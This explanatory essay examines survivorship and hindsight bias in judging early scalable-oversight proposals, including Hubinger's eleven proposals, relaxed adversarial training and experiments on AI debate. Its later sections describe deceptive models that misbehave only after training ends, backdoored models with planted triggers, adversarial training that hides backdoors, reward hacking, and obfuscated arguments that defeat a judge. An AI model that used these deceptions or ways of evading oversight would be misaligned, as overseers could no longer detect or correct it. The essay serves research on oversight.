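# Survivorship bias in judging alignment proposals that had to wait for capable models

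## What is survivorship bias, and how could it affect the record of alignment proposals?

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that passed some selection while ignoring those that did not. Investors make it when they judge fund managers only by the funds still open. People looking back on a period of research can make the same error by judging its ideas only by the ones still discussed.

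Between about 2016 and 2021, researchers proposed several ways for people to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than themselves, but no model at the time was good enough to test most of them. Once capable models existed, researchers tested some of the proposals with encouraging results, and people now cite those successes as evidence of foresight. Other proposals from the same years failed in part, were tested only in a weakened form, or were not tested at all. How much the successes prove depends on how many other proposals there were and what happened to them.

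### The average fund, counted two ways

Lipper Analytical Services, which tracks investment funds, once reported that 568 diversified US stock funds had earned an average of 13.39% in 1986. Ten years later, it put the 1986 average at 14.65%. The average was higher because it covered only the 434 of those funds that were still in business, as Damato explained in *Dead-and-Buried Funds Would Alter 'Averages' -- If Included* (1997). The other 134 had merged into other funds or closed, and poor returns are a prime reason funds do either. If both figures are simple averages, those 134 funds earned an average of about 9.3% in 1986.

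The distortion equals the share of funds missing from the list multiplied by the gap between the survivors' average return and that of the missing funds. Here that is 134/568 × (14.65 − 9.31), or about 1.26 percentage points. If funds closed for reasons unrelated to their returns, the gap would be close to zero, and leaving them out would barely change the average, however many were missing.

Estimates of survivorship bias in mutual fund returns vary. Damato cites a study by the economist Burton Malkiel in which funds that lasted from 1982 through 1991 gained 17.09% a year, against 15.69% for all funds. But preliminary figures from the data company Morningstar, covering roughly the decade to early 1997, showed no difference. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues followed 2,071 US funds between 1962 and 1995. The funds that disappeared trailed the survivors by about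 4% a year. The resulting bias was only 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples and about one point in samples longer than 15 years. Funds tend to close after several bad years and seldom after just one, so longer samples of surviving funds leave out more of the bad records.

Survivorship bias also makes an individual survivor look worse than it should, even as it makes the group look better, and people notice this second effect less. Allen, Cliff and Meerschaert (2018), in *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard*, looked at 6,660 hedge funds that reported returns at some point in the ten years to 2016. Only 882 had a complete record. The median return among those was 5.7% a year, and correcting for the others lowered it to 3.8%. A fund that earned 5% a year would therefore rank below the middle of the survivors but above the middle of the corrected list.

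Popular accounts usually illustrate survivorship bias with the statistician Abraham Wald, who is supposed to have told the US military in 1943 to put armour where returning bombers showed the fewest hits. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* found very little evidence that this happened. Wald's memoranda are technical and contain no advice on armour. But a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised ways to use data from the returning planes to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

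In one example from Wald's memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), 400 planes take off and 380 return, 60 of them with one to five hits. Wald assumed that enemy fire had downed all 20 missing planes and that every hit was equally dangerous, and calculated that a plane had about an 85% chance of surviving any one hit. He could not have calculated this from the damaged planes alone, because he also needed to know how many had taken off.

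### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, reprinted as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), students read a short account of a war between British and Gurkha forces and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those whose account ended with a British victory gave it 57.2%. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to reproduce the effect and two failed ones.

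Outcome bias is the mistake of letting a decision's outcome affect how we judge its quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had known the same things in both cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the study with 692 participants and found the effect again.

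Baron and Hershey accept that results can be evidence. Someone who cannot find out what the decision maker knew may reasonably treat a good result as a hint that the odds were good. An observer can also learn the odds from a series of similar decisions, though not from a single one. Both points apply to old research, because readers today seldom know what chance of success a researcher in 2018 gave an idea.

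A reader can make all of these errors about a single proposal, such as debate. In debate, proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, the person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right. If debate turns out to work, a reader who thinks anyone could have seen this coming in 2018 shows hindsight bias. A reader who calls the decision to work on debate wise merely because it succeeded shows outcome bias. A reader who concludes from debate's success that proposals of that period generally worked shows survivorship bias. A complete list of proposals corrects the survivorship bias but not the other two errors.

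### What the proposals were for

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. An alignment proposal describes a way to build, train or supervise a system so that it does this, and gives reasons to think the method would work. The first difficulty is stating the goal. A program that learns by trial and error needs a reward, which is a number it tries to increase. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a badly specified reward leads to reward hacking, in which the system raises the number without doing what its designers wanted.

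Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's judgments. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people pick the better of two outputs from a model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The first model then trains to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while a constraint keeps it close to a reference version of itself.

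All of this depends on people being able to tell which output is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks what happens when outputs exceed human understanding. A rater who can't check two long proofs, one valid and one with a hidden flaw, will probably choose the more convincing one, so the model will learn to be convincing.

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the method must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Most early proposals tried to meet this condition by using AI to strengthen human judgment. In amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, the model is trained to match the answers, and the process repeats. Recursive reward modelling uses AI assistants to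 help people evaluate other AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes both as ways of breaking a hard evaluation into simpler parts that people can supervise.

Debate and amplification had to wait for more capable models. Debate needs models that can argue a case and find the flaw in an opponent's, and amplification needs a model that gives useful answers to sub-questions. Language models in 2018 could do little of this. Researchers could build toy versions or ask people to play the models' roles, but they could not run the more important test, with models capable of doing the work. RLHF needs only a model whose outputs people can compare, so researchers could develop it on the systems they had. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces that work through papers from 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2022.

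### Where selection can enter the record

If researchers worked out proposals before any model could run them, and a few worked once capable models arrived, it doesn't follow that early theoretical work has a good record. That depends on how many proposals there were. Three successes out of four would be remarkable, but three out of thirty might be what one would expect from sensible people guessing. Telling these cases apart requires a cohort, which is a fixed list of proposals drawn up before their outcomes were known. It also requires knowing whether the proposals that drop out of view did worse than the ones that stay in it.

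Old proposals can drop out of view partly because newcomers learn about them mostly from later papers, which tend to repeat a short list. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* names amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the same three along with some newer approaches. Neither list includes market making, a proposal in which one model predicts what a person will finally believe and another looks for arguments that would shift that belief. Such omissions are reasonable because introductions have to be brief, but a reader who took either list for the whole field would be starting from a sample already filtered by later interest.

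Testing also selects among proposals. A team with money for one experiment will favour a proposal that current models can run and that yields a clear score. Debate is suitable because experimenters can choose questions they know the answers to, hide the answers from the judge, and count how often the judge is right. A proposal with a component that nobody knows how to build can't be tested this way. Its outcome is unknown rather than bad, and statisticians call such a case censored. A sound proposal can also go untested through bad luck, much as a sound fund can close. But there is no record of how an untested proposal would have done, whereas Lipper could look up what the 134 missing funds had earned.

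Proposals can also be missing from the record because nobody published them. Arb Research, a group that surveys work on AI safety, covers papers and blog posts but leaves out private documents, tweets and chat servers. It tries to include early and unclear work but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". If a researcher spends a month on a proposal, gets nowhere and writes nothing up, the proposal will not appear in any such survey. Failures plausibly go missing this way more often than successes do, but nobody knows how many have.

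Finally, people usually decide what counts as a success after the results are in. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues to the judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That result is a success if debate only has to beat consultancy in experiments, but only a start if it has to be used in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production. If reviewers applied the lenient standard to famous proposals and the strict one to obscure proposals, the record would look better than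 it is.

The fund industry has a related problem. Damato describes new funds whose track records included returns from before they opened to the public. Companies would want to cite such a history only if it was good, and Morningstar's president called the result "creation bias". Something similar can happen to alignment proposals. When a method succeeds, people may look for older proposals that resemble it and credit them with the success, but hardly anyone looks for the predecessors of a method that failed.

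### Four things the credit might go to

Even a complete record would leave open whether credit for a successful proposal belongs to the idea itself, its author's foresight, the practice of working ahead of capable models, or the funding of that work. Survivorship bias affects some of these judgments more than others.

Judgments of the idea itself are the least exposed to survivorship bias. If debate helps judges reach right answers, it does so regardless of what happened to market making. The other proposals matter here mainly because the best of twenty methods will look good partly by chance, and repeated tests can deal with that. Counting the failed proposals may even make the idea look better, as counting failed funds does for a surviving hedge fund, because the average it is compared with is then lower.

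Establishing that an author had foresight requires evidence of what the author believed at the time and how confidently. It also requires looking at the author's other predictions, including the bad ones, and distinguishing what each was about. One comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that the AI safety community was right about the trajectory of AI and leaves aside, as "a different debate", how much the community has changed about AI risk. Correctly predicting when capable models would arrive is also a different achievement from designing a method that works on them.

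Survivorship bias can do the most damage when judging the practice of working ahead of capable models, because that judgment depends on the whole cohort of proposals. Even a full count of outcomes would not be enough. If researchers with capable models would have come up with debate within a few weeks, having it years earlier was worth little. But an early failure may have saved later researchers from repeating it, a benefit that no list of successes will show.

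Funders have to consider what the work cost, what else the money could have bought, and whether the work would have gone ahead without it. One large success can make up for many failures, so a funder may have chosen well even if most of the proposals came to nothing. But the money must have helped produce that success, and in this field research attention and grants have often gone to different areas. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while AI governance received more money than its publications would predict.

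## Which proposals belong in the comparison?

Researchers have to choose a cohort of proposals before anyone knows the outcomes, so it is too late to compile one now. A researcher who tried would easily remember debate but would have to search for the ideas that led nowhere, and knowing the results would influence which borderline proposals she included.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes ways to build such AI with machine learning. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, posted it in May 2020 on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss their work. He released a paper version that December. His example of a successful predictive model was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could not have carried out most of the proposals.

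A later edit to the forum version of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* names two proposals that came out after the post, imitative generalization and market making, which bring the cohort to thirteen. The case for including them is slightly weaker, because Hubinger chose them after finishing his list and the paper version mentions only market making. Anyone counting successes should check whether the result changes without them.

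One reader asked in the comments for a new edition every year, with old proposals that "no longer seem at all viable" deleted. Hubinger liked the idea of a yearly edition but would not commit to keeping the post up to date. Regular updates would have made the post a better guide to the field, but each deletion would have biased the cohort by removing a likely failure.

| Proposal | How it would work | Shared parts |
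|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning + transparency tools | Train an agent where cooperation and honesty pay, then inspect it for deception | Transparency tools |
| Imitative amplification + intermittent oversight | Train a model to imitate a person who can consult it, and inspect each new version with help from the last | Amplification, transparency tools |
| Imitative amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Train the same way, but penalise the model throughout for any sign that it could cause a catastrophe | Amplification, relaxed adversarial training |
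| Approval-based amplification + relaxed adversarial training | Train a model to win the approval of a person who can consult it, with the same penalty | Amplification, relaxed adversarial training |
| Microscope AI | Train a model only to predict data, then study its insides to learn what it has learned | Transparency tools |
| STEM AI | Train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never models people | Transparency tools |
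| Narrow reward modelling + transparency tools | Learn a reward from human feedback for one kind of task, and halt in unfamiliar situations | Transparency tools |
| Recursive reward modelling + relaxed adversarial training | Use trained assistants to help people give the feedback that trains the next assistant | Relaxed adversarial training |
| Debate with transparency tools | Two copies of a model argue before a human judge and may inspect each other's insides | Transparency tools |
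| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective + relaxed adversarial training | Imitate a person who can consult the model, and also help that person earn reward in some task | Amplification, relaxed adversarial training |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning + relaxed adversarial training | Train an agent together with a model that learns to explain it, then discard the agent | Amplification, relaxed adversarial training |
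| Imitative generalization | Find human-readable knowledge that explains the training data, and use it to judge new cases | Later addition |
| Market making | One model predicts what a person will finally believe, and another looks for arguments that would shift that belief | Later addition |

Transparency tools are methods for looking inside a model to see how it reaches its outputs.

### Hubinger's four criteria

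Hubinger judged every proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness.

Outer alignment concerns whether we would like a model that really pursued the goal that training rewards. Inner alignment concerns whether training produces a model that pursues that goal. Suppose a company trains a model to give answers that customers rate highly. If customers prefer flattery, the result is bad even when training works perfectly, so outer alignment has failed. If customers judge answers well but the model learns to behave only while it can tell that it is in training, inner alignment has failed.

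A proposal is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system can do the work people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger included both criteria because even a perfectly safe method does not make the world safer if nobody uses it or if it produces nothing useful.

His verdicts were mostly conditional. He thought microscope AI and STEM AI were probably not outer aligned, because a model that predicts perfectly, or solves scientific problems perfectly, might in theory come to pursue its own aims, but he thought inspection might prevent this in practice. He had larger doubts about their performance. Microscope AI gives people knowledge and leaves them to act on it, which may be too slow for many jobs. STEM AI could cure diseases but could not help with alignment research, because its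 safety comes from not modeling people.

The criteria also limit what a single experiment can show. Counting how often judges pick the right answer after a debate gives evidence about outer alignment, because it measures whether honest arguments win, but it reveals little about whether the debaters have hidden goals.

In the comments, one reader made something close to a forecast by grading all eleven proposals on how far they could be trusted in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got the only "high". Debate was one of four graded "low", and only reinforcement learning with transparency tools did worse. This was one person's opinion, but it is a useful check on the feeling that debate was always the obvious favourite.

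### What the list leaves out

Hubinger wrote that the list did not cover all existing proposals and that the versions on it were his own, which the proposals' inventors might not endorse. So if an experiment contradicts his version of recursive reward modelling, the method's inventors may fairly reply that they never proposed the part that failed.

He also restricted the list to plans for building advanced AI directly with machine learning. That excluded work on a fundamentally different basis for AI and attempts to get countries to agree not to build it. The people he thanked for comments and most of the posts he cited came from the same small community. A good idea that a university robustness researcher published at a machine learning conference in 2019 could easily be missing.

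The cohort has some survivorship bias of its own, because Hubinger set out to compare "current leading candidates", which excluded proposals that researchers had tried and dropped between 2016 and early 2020. It can show what happened to ideas that looked good in 2020, but not how many earlier ideas had already been dropped.

Survivorship bias could also apply to the overview itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still cites it, while other lists from the period may have been forgotten. If people remember a list better when its entries do well, the cohort could look slightly better than it should, but this could not have changed which entries Hubinger included.

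### Why thirteen entries are fewer than thirteen tests

Five of the original eleven proposals have amplification in their names, five have relaxed adversarial training (penalising a model for bad behaviour that nobody can trigger directly), and four have both. Hubinger also called recursive reward modelling effectively a form of amplification, which would raise the first count to six. The five proposals outside this family all depend on transparency tools, and he said in the comments that every approach on the list needs some ability to interpret models for inner alignment to work.

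Proposals that share a part tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose relaxed adversarial training has a 50% chance of working, and each of the five proposals that depend on it also needs something else with a separate 50% chance. Each proposal then succeeds 25% of the time. If the five shared nothing, all of them would fail about 24% of the time. Because they share a part, they all fail about 52% of the time. Five failures would therefore be much weaker evidence against early alignment research than they appear, and five successes would also be weaker evidence for it.

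The total is also partly arbitrary, because Hubinger could have reached fifteen or twenty by recombining the same parts. When a reader asked how many entries a full list would need, he answered that many of the extra ones would be combinations of this kind, such as recursive reward modelling with intermittent oversight.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that most alignment schemes implicitly rely on aligned helper systems to train or check the main system. If helpers are easy to fool, debate and amplification could fail for the same reason, even though their designs look quite different.

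### Rules for deciding what happened to each proposal

Two people applying the rules below should usually reach the same verdict. The rules compare each experiment with the proposal as Hubinger described it, so a later method gets no credit merely for resembling the proposal.

- Supported as proposed: researchers ran all the named parts together, with AI models in the AI roles, and the proposal did better than a reasonable alternative.
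- Supported in part: at least one named part did its intended job in an experiment, but the whole has not had such a test.
- Failed a test of a stated assumption: the proposal depends on a claim that its author wrote down, and an experiment found the claim false in conditions that matter to the proposal.
- Tried only in weakened form: every experiment replaced an essential part with something easier, or gave the method an easier job.
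- Untested: a proper search found no experiment on any essential part.

An entry can have two labels, since one part of a proposal may work while another assumption fails. An entry stays unclassified until someone has searched thoroughly for tests, because calling a proposal "untested" means that there are no tests of it anywhere in the literature.

Most disagreements will be over whether an entry is supported in part or tried only in weakened form. That depends on whether the method did the job the proposal needed done. Recognising a fault that experimenters planted is easier than finding one that nobody knew about, even with the same software.

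### Four proposals that depend on looking inside the model

Narrow reward modelling is the easiest of these proposals to classify. It applies RLHF to one kind of task. In Hubinger's version, the agent also learns to halt when a situation differs too much from its training, and people inspect both the agent and the reward model.

Developers went on to use RLHF widely for chat assistants. Calling the proposal supported in part fits the rules better than the alternative, since learning a reward from feedback worked. Hubinger had asked whether reward modelling was an efficient way to train systems for vaguely defined tasks, and RLHF showed that it could be. That is evidence that the proposal is competitive, but hardly any evidence that it is safe. A reader could instead call the proposal tried only in weakened form, because chat assistants are not narrow and because the halting rule and the inspections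 were supposed to supply much of the safety.

Reinforcement learning with transparency tools trains agents in an environment where cooperative, honest and correctable ones do best, in the hope of repeating whatever made humans cooperative. People then inspect the trained agent and start again if they find something wrong. Hubinger's example of existing work was OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which agents learned by competing and cooperating in a simulated world. He worried that agents might learn to cooperate with each other but not with us. He also thought inspection could catch an agent that had learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that was trying to fool the inspectors.

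A good test would therefore need both an environment that rewards honesty and an inspection that can find deception. A generous reader might accept a successful inspection of any agent trained by reinforcement learning as partial support, but a stricter one would also want that environment, since without it the proposal is just ordinary training followed by a check.

Microscope AI needs a model that only predicts, tools that can confirm that it only predicts, and people who learn something useful from its internals. Researchers often look inside models to find out how they work, but this falls short of the proposal, which aims to learn about the data. If researchers extracted a fact that experts already knew, some readers would see partial support for the proposal and others would see a weakened trial of it. New knowledge that improved an actual decision would satisfy both groups.

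The mathematical achievements of general language models are poor evidence about STEM AI, because those models learn from human writing and so acquire the knowledge about people that the proposal excludes. Specialised systems are closer to the proposal, and in 2020 Hubinger pointed to progress on protein folding and theorem proving. Such systems could count as a weakened form of STEM AI, though a reader could object that their builders left data about people out of training only because the task didn't need it, and never checked what the systems were modelling.

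Apart from narrow reward modelling, these proposals remain unclassified, and a tally should carry them as unknown.

### Relaxed adversarial training

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. But the adversary cannot construct some of these inputs in advance. Hubinger's post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed the basic method. RSA-2048 is a very large number whose factors nobody knows. A deceptive model could wait to misbehave until someone published the factors and it saw them. No adversary could catch it without first factoring the number.

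More testing helps less than one might hope, even with a model that has no such plan. Suppose a model misbehaves with some fixed probability at each step, and we initially know nothing about that probability. If it behaves well for n steps in training, the chance that it misbehaves at least once in the next m steps is m/(n + m + 1). This chance is about one half when the model is used for as many steps as it was trained.

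Christiano made the adversary's task easier by asking it only to describe a dangerous situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. The product of the two estimates approximates the risk, and training reduces the largest such risk. The overseer is an amplified version of the model, usually a person with the model's help, so this method also depends on amplification.

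Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* later supported the worry behind the proposal. The researchers trained language models to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Adversarial training could teach the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor instead of removing it.

Latent adversarial training comes closest to testing the solution. Its adversary alters the numbers that pass between the model's layers, within a set limit, rather than writing or describing an input. These changes push the model towards bad behaviour, and the model is trained to behave well anyway. If a particular internal state triggers misbehaviour, the adversary can produce that state without first finding an input that would. The basic technique dates from 2018, before Hubinger's list, so it derives at most partly from the proposal.

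In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), the adversary tried to make the model do badly. This improved resistance to failures in image and language tasks without using examples that triggered them, although training for robustness sometimes made models worse at handling new kinds of failure. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had the adversary aim for specific harmful outputs. They tried to remove planted backdoors from five language models without knowing the triggers. Preference training alone mostly failed, but adding latent adversarial training greatly reduced the backdoor behaviour in all five models. For the trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", preference training alone raised a safety score from −10.1 to −4.3, while the combination raised it to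 2.5.

This is a good result, but planted backdoors are an unreliable stand-in for deception that develops by itself. A replication of Anthropic's study, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that a backdoor's durability depended on the model and even on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model during training. Training a 70-billion-parameter model to talk like a pirate removed its backdoor, but the backdoor came back when the model was trained to talk normally again. Sheshadri and colleagues compared methods on the same backdoored models, so fragile backdoors cannot explain why one method beat the other. Fragile backdoors could still make the winning method look more thorough than it is.

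Work in 2026 has mostly tried to widen the range of failures that training covers. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) trained some layers of a model to bring back a bad behaviour and other layers to block it. They did not need the trigger to remove a backdoor that made models write insecure code, but they did have to anticipate the kind of harm and plant a toy backdoor that caused it. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on 66 statements about personality traits instead of listing harms.

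In October, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that earlier versions show the model too narrow a set of harmful behaviours. Their adversary searches for several internal changes at once, each of which must affect the model's behaviour in a different way. They report better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) on models with seven or eight billion parameters. In November, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) described a related method in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that works on the model's text instead of its internal numbers. They started a model partway through its own recorded bad answers and rewarded it for recovering. On a 20-billion-parameter model, this cut the rate of a planted cheating behaviour from 70.3% to 2.0%, while ordinary training on good examples cut it to 5.9%.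 But they assumed someone had already found the behaviour.

By the rules above, relaxed adversarial training has been tried only in weakened form. Hubinger wanted pressure against deception throughout training, before a model could learn to hide anything, with an overseer to judge the risk. The backdoor experiments repaired finished models, mostly small ones, and had no overseer. They do support the idea the proposal rests on, that an adversary can do useful work without finding the input that sets off the bad behaviour. A reader could therefore call the method supported in part, but the more convincing reading is that the experiments gave it an easier job. None of the five proposals that include it can count as supported as proposed until someone tests the full version.

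## How has debate done in tests since models learned to argue?

Debate began as a plan for training AI systems, but most experiments have tested only whether hearing a debate helps a judge find the right answer.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game for two players. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge picks the player who said the most true and useful things. One player's gain is the other's loss. A model learns the game by playing against copies of itself, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the model's answers directly.

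Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until it reaches a point she can settle, not compare every destination. A debater who abandons the line loses.

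The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues also hoped that ordinary training methods would find this strategy, and that the resulting model would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures. Either hope could fail even if the claim about lying is true.

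### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this argument, a fast computer program, H, stands in for the human judge. Alone, H can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If one AI system gives it an answer with supporting evidence, H can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku.

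A second AI system extends this. Alice wins a two-statement debate about a question q if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every reply y Bob could make. Longer debates add more layers of "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, H can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

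For example, Alice says how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

This result assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes on the final step. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and listed ways debate could fail with real people. For example, a judge might refuse to give up a false belief or might not understand the arguments.

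"AI safety via debate", the paper that proposed the method, included an experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image and named different digits, one of them correct. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. With six random pixels the judge was right 59.4% of the time, but when the players chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of games. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

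The liar had to name a digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment also involved no language, and the players could not lie about a pixel. It showed that evidence chosen by two opponents can be better than random evidence, but it did not compare debate with a single player choosing all the pixels.

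### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a more serious problem they had found in debates between people. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps so that nobody can tell which step is wrong. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) write that the flaw in these obfuscated arguments is in a part that is easy to state but extremely hard to refute.

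Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to say where the argument fails. If she can only guess, she has a 1% chance of picking the false step, and the judge will almost certainly see her attack a sound one, so the false argument is easier to make than to refute. This problem did not arise in the 2018 theory because its debaters had unlimited computing power and could find any flaw.

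### Debates about a hidden story

The first large studies with people used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for competing answers, then showed the arguments to judges who had not read the full text. The arguments did not make the judges significantly more accurate, whether there was one round or two.

Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the set-up. Human debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge could see only the verified quotations they showed from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where they heard from only one expert. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors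 in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Debate did not show the same benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models as the debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, as the 2018 proposal would predict.

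In both of these successful studies, the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not read, so some of the benefit may have come from passing on information. Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 by adding tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The case without hidden text is more worrying for oversight, because a supervisor of very capable AI may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

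### Judges who already hold a view

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested this on contested claims, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate improved the judges' accuracy more than a single adviser did.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used claims about little-known technologies. They arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim in turns of at most 100 words. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, and each judged only one debate.

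Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. Even after debate, judges were only a little more accurate than a coin toss. When the researchers asked about a different claim on the same topic, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a change that could easily be chance.

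Groups of judges did better. Votes weighted by judge raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This supports a specific suggestion Irving and colleagues made in 2018, that using several judges, or giving better judges more weight, might reduce bias.

AI judges gained less. When the researchers gave them no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Discussion among similar AI judges could also make their judgments worse. Judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with the wrong answer abandoned theirs, even when they had been more confident. Any plan to replace human judges with cheaper AI judges has to address these problems.

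### When does debate help an AI judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. One model, the proposer, solves a programming task or logic puzzle. A critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

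Tests reported in May 2026 showed gains from debate for three of five pairings of debater and judge. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points. The judges that did not benefit tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight combinations of models and task. The table gives the judge's score in each, where 1 is perfect. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

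| Task and models (debater / judge) | Solution only | Solution and its defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
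| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

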